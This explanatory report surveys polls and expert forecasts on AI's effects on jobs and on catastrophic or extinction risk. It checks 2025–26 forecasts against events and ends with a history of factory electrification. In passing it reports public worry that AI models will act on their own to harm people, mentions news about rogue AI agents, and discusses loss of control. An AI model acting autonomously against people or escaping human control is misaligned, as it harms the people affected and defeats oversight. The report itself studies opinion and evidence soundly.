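Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compares workers' worries with the share of their occupation's tasks for which people already use Claude. Workers in the most exposed quarter were three times as likely as those in the least exposed quarter to mention a threat to their own role, and software engineers worried more than elementary school teachers did. This pattern is some evidence that workers do not assume automation only happens to others.

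But the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Everyone interviewed was a Claude user, and the researchers had Claude infer people's occupations and worries from what they happened to mention. Engineers may also have learned that their jobs are at risk from the news rather than from their own work. And a worker can correctly judge how her job's risk compares with that of other jobs while underestimating the risk to all of them.

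Direct experience of AI also has no single clear effect on how people see their prospects. In those interviews, people whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about their jobs than people whose work it had sped up a little. But when Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users from April 2026, the people who delegated most to Claude expected it to take on more of their tasks and were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The results may differ because delegating is not the same as working faster. Who delegates may also matter, since managers made up 23% of that sample and a person who runs a business keeps the gains when AI does the work.

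The companion report on Anthropic's workforce suggests another reason why people can expect job losses but feel safe themselves. Zhou reports that entry-level recruits fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, and that about a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. If other employers also adjust by recruiting fewer people, an experienced worker can be right both that her job is safe and that there will be fewer jobs. Consistent with this, early-career workers were the most worried in both of Anthropic's surveys of Claude users. Surveys about people's own jobs would also tend to miss those with the most to lose, because a graduate who can't get a first job has no work hours to estimate.

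## Catastrophic risk: widespread public worry and divided experts

Workers can believe AI will take other people's jobs and not their own, but they can't exempt themselves from a disaster that threatens everyone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reports that 38% of US adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 11% were not concerned at all. In surveys of experts, respondents usually estimate the probability of such a disaster, and their answers range from zero to near certainty.

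### What Americans worry about

Other polls from the same autumn also found widespread worry about losing control of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though about as many want the government to prioritise protecting workers.

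Democrats are more alarmed than Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Pew had found a gap of only seven points between the parties when it asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI. The wider gap in YouGov's poll may reflect President Trump's public opposition to slowing AI development.

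People rank loss of control below human misuse of AI when they have to compare the two. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

In Anthropic's Public Record, a late-2025 survey, 64% of Americans named job loss as a fear. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone above the lowest point as worried. By this generous measure, 56% worried about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority, but every harm worried at least a quarter. The share worried about AI "going rogue" was therefore between a quarter and a half, lower than the shares for criminal use, surveillance and terrorism.

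That is well below Quinnipiac's 73%. Quinnipiac asked everyone directly about human survival, whereas Anthropic's respondents had to pick the danger out of a long list. Quinnipiac also polled after months of news about rogue AI agents. It phoned random numbers, while Anthropic used an opt-in panel.

Anthropic notes that each of the most common fears has a precedent in an older technology, such as factory automation or social media. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people may find it harder to see as a personal threat. But people also worry about things they haven't experienced. About a fifth of those who feared dependence on AI said they would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not fear it.

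Some critics think the debate about extinction distracts people from harms that already exist. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. They were much more worried about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about future catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

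The experiments are good evidence that worrying about one risk does not make readers worry less about another. They cannot show whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another in a legislature with limited time or a research funder with a limited budget. O'Donovan and colleagues' complaint is mainly about those institutions, since they want policymakers to work on present harms rather than speculate about future ones.

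### Why concern is not a probability

Quinnipiac's question, which Roser quotes, was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern, because a respondent only has to think the threat possible. Roser fairly concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk, but the poll doesn't show whether they think that risk is one in three or one in a thousand.

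Two people might both say they are "somewhat concerned" about extinction while disagreeing about how likely it is. One might give it a 1% chance and find that alarming, because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. The other might give it a 30% chance but think it is generations away and beyond his influence. A pollster who converted their answers into probabilities would assign both the same one.

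People can also worry about catastrophe while expecting life to continue much as it is. If a person gives extinction a 5% chance by 2100 and spreads the risk evenly over the years, the chance in any one year is about 0.07%. She should expect any given year to be normal, and it makes sense for her to keep paying into a pension. She can still think that a 5% chance of extinction is a reason for governments to act.

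Some pollsters have asked the public how likely extinction from AI is. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier US survey in which the most common estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters said in early summer that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. That is a large share, but it is far below the 73% who are concerned, so most concerned people evidently do not think extinction is likely.

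### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most cited expert figure is 5%, the median in a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. In one version of the question, which set no deadline, respondents estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment includes futures where people survive but are no longer in charge. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large-scale one of expert AI forecasts.

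*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The survey can therefore support quite different headlines. Half the researchers gave a chance of 5% or less, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a halt, cites a related question from the same survey, on which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

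Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, was among about 20,000 people invited to take part in the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his argument that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. If many sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high.

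AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends it in its *FAQ*. Everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and the median was 5% for three of the four question versions and 10% for the other. This is a good answer to the charge that one badly worded question produced the result, but not to Dietterich's objection, because people who refused to take part answered none of the versions. The 10% also raises a problem for the survey. That version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, yet the median for the broader question was 5%.

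In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% concerned existential risk and 4.0% concerned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common answers. O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives.

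But their result is consistent with the 2023 survey, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. Experts, like the public, do not always worry about a risk in proportion to how likely they think it is. The two groups also rank their worries similarly, with loss of control below misuse and jobs.

### Two groups of forecasters

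In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent several months forecasting disasters and trying to persuade one another. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, *extinction* meant that AI reduced the human population below 5,000, and *catastrophe* meant that it killed more than 10% of people within five years.

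The Forecasting Research Institute collected the newest expert forecasts of catastrophe from its panel, LEAP, in May and June 2026. It published separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress to 2030.

| AI-caused event by 2100 | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| Extinction | US college graduates | 2% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
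| Catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, if AI progress is slow | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% |
| Catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | LEAP experts, 2026 | 10% |

Experts in 2026 gave a lower figure even under rapid progress than experts in 2022 gave overall. This does not show that experts have become less worried, because the 2022 group consisted of about 30 AI specialists, while LEAP also includes many economists and policy staff.

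In 2022, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction differed by a factor of eight. Ezra Karger, who worked on both studies, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that whether the ratio or the percentage-point gap matters depends on how the estimates are used. If a government multiplies the probability by the number of deaths to decide how much to spend, the two estimates lead to answers that differ eightfold. If it only wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5%, it needs to know the levels, because the experts' 12% is above that limit and the superforecasters' 2% is below it.

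Superforecasters and experts still disagreed when a follow-up survey asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, so their disagreement was not mainly about how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure. According to Karger, the more concerned forecasters doubted that developers would manage to align AI with human values and expected people to use powerful systems anyway. The others trusted regulation and human caution more, and some pointed out that killing everyone would be hard because millions of people live in remote places.

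Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The participants who did this best gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of the experts, the median estimate of extinction risk was 0.24%, though that group was only five people. Hadshar warns against reading much into this, because superforecasters scored higher overall only by better predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a small circle who often discuss forecasts.

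Months of argument did not bring the groups together, and a smaller project did little better at reaching agreement on the probability of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that project, whose 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

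### How far the numbers depend on who and what

Public figures disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligent AI. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10–20%. Such lists favour people known for strong opinions. Audiences at public events are also unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50% among attendees before a Harvard event on the subject. Their question was adapted from the one to which AI researchers gave a median answer of 5%.

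Differing definitions of "catastrophe" make estimates as hard to compare as differences in who is asked. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in three anonymous rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, according to the study's announcement, *New paper*. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. The 10% threshold is nearly thirty times that figure, but "catastrophic" could mean $100 billion in financial losses in the later study, while in the tournament it meant hundreds of millions of deaths.

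A person who asks a chatbot would not learn how divided the experts are. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of the explanations they gave, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models probably repeat an average of what people have written, so their answers suggest an agreement that does not exist.

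### A gap in probability or in priority

The public's estimates of extinction risk fall within the range of expert estimates, but that range is so wide, from 0% to 70%, that almost any estimate would. The tournament's organisers put their question to 912 college graduates, whose median of 2% was between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Rethink Priorities' median of 15% is higher than all of these but lower than many individual experts' estimates.

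The public's estimate also depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people examples of rare events and asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage, and the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Someone who answers "2%" may mean only that the event is unlikely, without having compared it with other rare events such as being struck by lightning. The experts' estimates may also have been influenced by what they were shown, since the tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%.

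The gap is clearer for smaller disasters, such as an event that kills 50 people, which LEAP's public respondents thought much less likely than its experts did. The experts most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. These dangers are less familiar from films than a robot uprising, which may be why the public thinks of them less.

The public also gives catastrophic risk a low priority. Only 6% of voters surveyed by The Argument put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI off that list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Unprompted awareness is also low. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports four small surveys in which the share aware of the risk rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24%, though it describes the method as rough. Many of the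 people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned had probably not been thinking about human survival before the interviewer called.

In six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China, Coleman and Caviola (2023) found that participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing human extinction. The median American participant put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be about 30% before preventing extinction became the highest priority.

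Superforecasters seem to set a much lower bar for prioritizing AI risk. They put the chance of extinction from AI below half a percent, yet gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among existential risks. The comparison is not quite fair, because they did not have to weigh AI against hospitals or wages.

Experts as a whole do not give catastrophic risk a high priority either, since few of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey named it as their main worry. The difference in priority is therefore mostly between a small group of specialists in catastrophic risk and everyone else, including most people who build AI.

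How much people prioritize a risk can change much faster than how likely they think it is. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI with abortion before the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Jain thinks the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will change this. For the most extreme risks, a crisis might come too late to serve as a warning.

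## Forecasts checked against events up to late 2026

Some forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are already out of date. AI's abilities have grown faster than every group expected, and the public's forecast was the furthest off on the longest-range question that can now be judged. The heavy job losses that most of the public expects have not appeared, although some young people are finding it harder to get hired.

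### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems as the most important in mathematics and offered a prize for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel forecast how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The median expert answered 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. According to LEAP, the public and the superforecasters gave much the same answers.

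AI had solved two of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems by the end of November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found by working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

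The median expert had given a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline. The most optimistic quarter of experts, who gave it at least a 50% chance by 2030, came closer. Many doubters had argued that AI could recombine known techniques but not invent the concepts that such a problem needs. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

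The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was wrong about which company would succeed, but his timing was off by only a few months. Most of the doubters had ignored his remark or dismissed it as corporate publicity, which is usually a reasonable response to a chief executive's promises.

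Forecasters seem to have been slow to update as the evidence came in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. A forecast for one named problem should be later than a forecast for any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but this one was still nine years away.

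Under LEAP's rules, however, none of this counts yet. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which must first have been published in a qualifying outlet for at least two years and have won general acceptance among mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution had to be in print by the end of 2025. Mayland noticed this and gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

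The Riemann proof cannot qualify before late 2028. It may not qualify even by 2030, because the institute took more than seven years to approve the Poincaré solution.

### What a Brier score measures

The *Brier score* is a common way to grade a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

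| Forecast for the Millennium question | Probability | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median expert, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mayland, by 2040 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The score, for which lower is better, gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance can expect to score 0.16 on average if she says 20%, 0.20 if she rounds down to zero, and 0.25 if she says 50%.

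Scoring by the official resolution can also reward a forecast for reasons that have little to do with AI. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", so Mayland will beat the median expert. If the mathematics itself were scored, the answer would be "yes" and he would do worse than the median expert. His 2% was in effect a good forecast about the Clay Institute's procedures. As with the panel's vote on rapid progress, choosing a question that could be settled without dispute made the answer depend on something other than what AI can do.

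A few scores like these are not enough to rank the groups. The public, the experts and the superforecasters gave nearly the same answers on the Millennium question, so they will get nearly the same scores. Even when answers differ, luck strongly affects the scores. Suppose one group gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and the true chance is 20%. The event will still happen one time in five, and the group that said 60% will then get the better score. Over twenty unrelated questions like this, that group would come out ahead only about once in a hundred tries.

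The questions about AI are related. The Millennium forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 concern the same event at three dates, and both they and the forecasts about software depend on how fast AI models improve. In a year of fast progress, everyone who expects fast progress looks skilled on all the questions at once, so twenty such questions are little better evidence of skill than one.

Researchers therefore judge forecasters on far more questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The Forecasting Research Institute designed ForecastBench to compare AI models with superforecasters and the public. The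 test continually adds new questions and, according to Epoch AI, adjusts the Brier score for each question's difficulty. LEAP may allow similar comparisons in a few years, when enough of its questions have come due.

### The length of a software task

A second check uses METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. In spring 2026, every group's median forecast for the end of the year was between 3 and 3.5 hours at 80% reliability, and a model reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives time horizons at 50% reliability.

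METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is probably for a 50% success rate, the rate in METR's best-known chart, so it is not directly comparable with the panel's forecasts.

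In early spring, the best horizons were about 12 hours at 50% reliability and about an hour and a half at 80%, a ratio of eight to one. Dividing a 40-hour week by eight gives a rough conversion of 5 hours. A second rough conversion, doubling May's 3 hours 6 minutes every 3.6 months, gives about ten and a half hours by 20 November.

All three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low on either estimate. By the higher estimate, models passed the eight-hour mark in autumn 2026. By the lower estimate, they will pass it early in 2027 if the doubling continues. The panel's median dates for that mark ranged from 2028 among superforecasters to 2037 among the public. This is the best evidence that the public expected the slowest progress in capabilities, though it comes from a single question.

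The groups also disagree about when AI will beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, the same order as for the eight-hour tasks.

People who know the measure well have also been too cautious. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best horizon at 50% reliability would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The horizon of a working week that Faisal reports is about the level she had given only a 20% chance of exceeding.

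METR's estimate for that 12-hour model had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, because its test contained few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time barely changed, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. May's result could therefore be anywhere from about an hour and twenty minutes to seven hours. The groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were half an hour apart, so the measure is far too imprecise to show which group understood the technology best.

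METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models have improved most where a computer can check the answer. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

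*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

LEAP's question was about METR's test, and a forecast of 2037 was far too late for it. A person who gave that answer with her own office in mind may have been less wrong than this suggests.

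### The job losses people expect

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years, a forecast that can't be checked until the 2040s. Workers have also made shorter-term forecasts. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their own job to generative AI within two years at 20%.

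In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers gave themselves a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within a year, and the actual rate was about 16%. Workers are apparently quite good at judging their ordinary risk of job loss.

Many workers put the chance below 5%, including 53% of those who did not use AI at work and 40% of those who did. A minority with much higher answers pulls the average up.

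So far, the people who answered below 5% look closer to being right. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,250 US workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them win a promotion or other advancement. The job losses work out to under 1% of workers a year, while the average answer of a 20% chance over two years implies about 10% a year. The poll relies on workers knowing why they lost a job, and it leaves out graduates who were never hired. Hartley and colleagues first asked all workers their question in March 2026, so the two years end in 2028. Losses would have to run at roughly ten times the rate in the poll for the average answer to come true.

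Hartley and colleagues also looked for signs of job losses in job advertisements and the government's monthly household survey. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared how they changed as generative AI spread. If AI were destroying jobs, the higher-ranked occupations should have advertised fewer openings and lost more workers than the others. The estimates were in that direction, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error were narrow enough to rule out job losses on the scale people fear.

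Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no link between firms' adoption of AI and employment in Denmark. The Yale Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment in the United States in its 14 October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

So far, experts' forecasts about jobs have been closer to events than the public's, and those of the economists who expected little change by 2030 have been the closest.

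### Young workers

The strongest evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the first version, from August 2025, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The gap was 16% in the November version and 19% in the August 2026 revision, which has data up to June. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

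The 19% gap measures young people's employment in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, not the share of jobs lost. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would leave the exposed ones at about 89, a fall of 11%. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it is concentrated where AI does the task in place of a person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of displacement across the whole economy.

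They do not claim that AI caused the gap. It persists when they exclude technology firms and account for higher interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for workers' education. Some of the occupations had also begun to diverge before generative AI arrived, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Two government research papers from the autumn link exposure to AI with worse job outcomes. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, but are not losing jobs any faster. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by subject. Among those with the most exposed degrees,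 initial employment has fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them take work in lower-paying industries.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, reached a different result. They reasoned that any harm to graduates from AI should first show in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July or August compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same under a wider definition of unemployment that also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking.

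These findings can all be true. Fairlie and Wu looked at recent graduates as a whole, so a five-point fall among those with the most exposed degrees could easily be missed. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers average earnings but does not raise the unemployment rate. If AI is the cause, the harm so far is worse first jobs and longer job searches for a limited group. Few people who tell pollsters that AI will lead to fewer jobs are likely to mean this.

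### Whether the losses are only late

People who expect heavy job losses can argue that it is too early to judge. Earlier technologies took decades to change workplaces, and most of the job data predates the AI models of autumn 2026. Employers with less work usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and the payroll records show this pattern.

Figures on how much people use AI support this reply. Hartley and colleagues found that the share of US workers using generative AI at work levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s during 2025. The median user spent five hours a week on it. If that user is typical and works a 40-hour week, AI assists with between 4% and 5% of all work hours, hardly more than the 4.1% estimate for late 2024. So little use is unlikely to cause mass unemployment. The same figures also cast doubt on the forecast by LEAP's experts, who expected AI to assist with 18% of work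 hours by 2030. The public's forecast of 10% looks more accurate so far, though this question concerns how much people use AI, not what it can do.

Workers' fears may also have a real basis. Workers who use AI for ten more hours a week put their chance of losing their job to it 3.2 percentage points higher, even when compared with people in similar occupations. Those who use AI for the core of their job, such as programming, are more afraid than those who use it to draft text. Hartley and colleagues think workers are learning from experience what AI can replace. If so, workers may understand what AI can do but misjudge how quickly their employers will act on it.

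The reply that job losses are only late can excuse any forecast unless it comes with a date. A worker who expected to lose her job within two years and loses it after ten was still wrong about the timing, and she may have put off buying a house in the meantime. Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, or by May 2030. LEAP's median expert expects slightly more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than at the start of 2025. A rise in dismissals among experienced workers in exposed occupations well before then would be a sign that the losses were only late.

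## Electric factories and the automation scare: what was expected and what happened

People who say that AI's effects on work are only delayed often cite the electrification of American factories, which brought big productivity gains about forty years after the first power stations opened. Those who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment often cite the 1960s, when many Americans feared automation but unemployment then fell. In both cases, engineers, campaigners or officials wrote down their predictions, and the records of what followed are good enough to check them against.

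### A motor where the steam engine had been

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity. The first light bulbs and power stations were about as old in 1900 as the first microprocessors were in 1990, according to David, whom Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. By the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machines.

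*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical factory of the 1880s. One steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Workers had to tighten the belts and fill the oilers by hand. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even if that meant carrying the work back and forth across the building.

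Manufacturers probably first drove machines with electricity in 1883. For the next decade, most who tried it replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but its shafts and belts stayed the same.

In the 1890s some companies moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. One department could then work overtime without turning the shafts in all the others. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of production, so even a quarter off the coal bill lowered total costs by less than 1%. Factory owners who had paid for the change were often disappointed, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

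The big gains came with *unit drive*, in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work required and lift heavy parts with cranes. Factories also became cleaner and better lit. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, collected reports from manufacturers and found that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. A superintendent at a locomotive works told engineers that he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

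### Why the redesign took so long

Unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive, because the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. But the main obstacle was the existing buildings. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that an owner whose steam-driven plant still worked could not profit from scrapping it. The best electric factories therefore spread only as fast as companies built new plants. Owners who added motors to an old plant often paid for both systems.

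Other industries also had to change. Makers of machine tools had designed their products for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive. In 1909 most electric motors in factories ran on electricity generated on site, and small companies could rarely afford to generate their own. Regional power companies then expanded and cut their prices, and by 1919 most factory motors ran on purchased electricity.

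Few people knew how to design an electric factory. David thought that architects and engineers had to work out the details plant by plant, in many industries and places, before the country had enough experienced people. The Detroit Edison Company recognized this early, and from 1905 it lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering work for free.

The table combines Devine's figures for the spread of electric motors with his productivity indexes for US manufacturing, which start from 100 in 1879.

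| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors went from supplying almost no factory power to supplying half of it in the first twenty years of the century, while output per hour grew slowly and output per dollar of capital fell. Then output per hour rose by 72% in a decade. David and Wright's broader measure, output relative to labour and capital together, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a shared cause.

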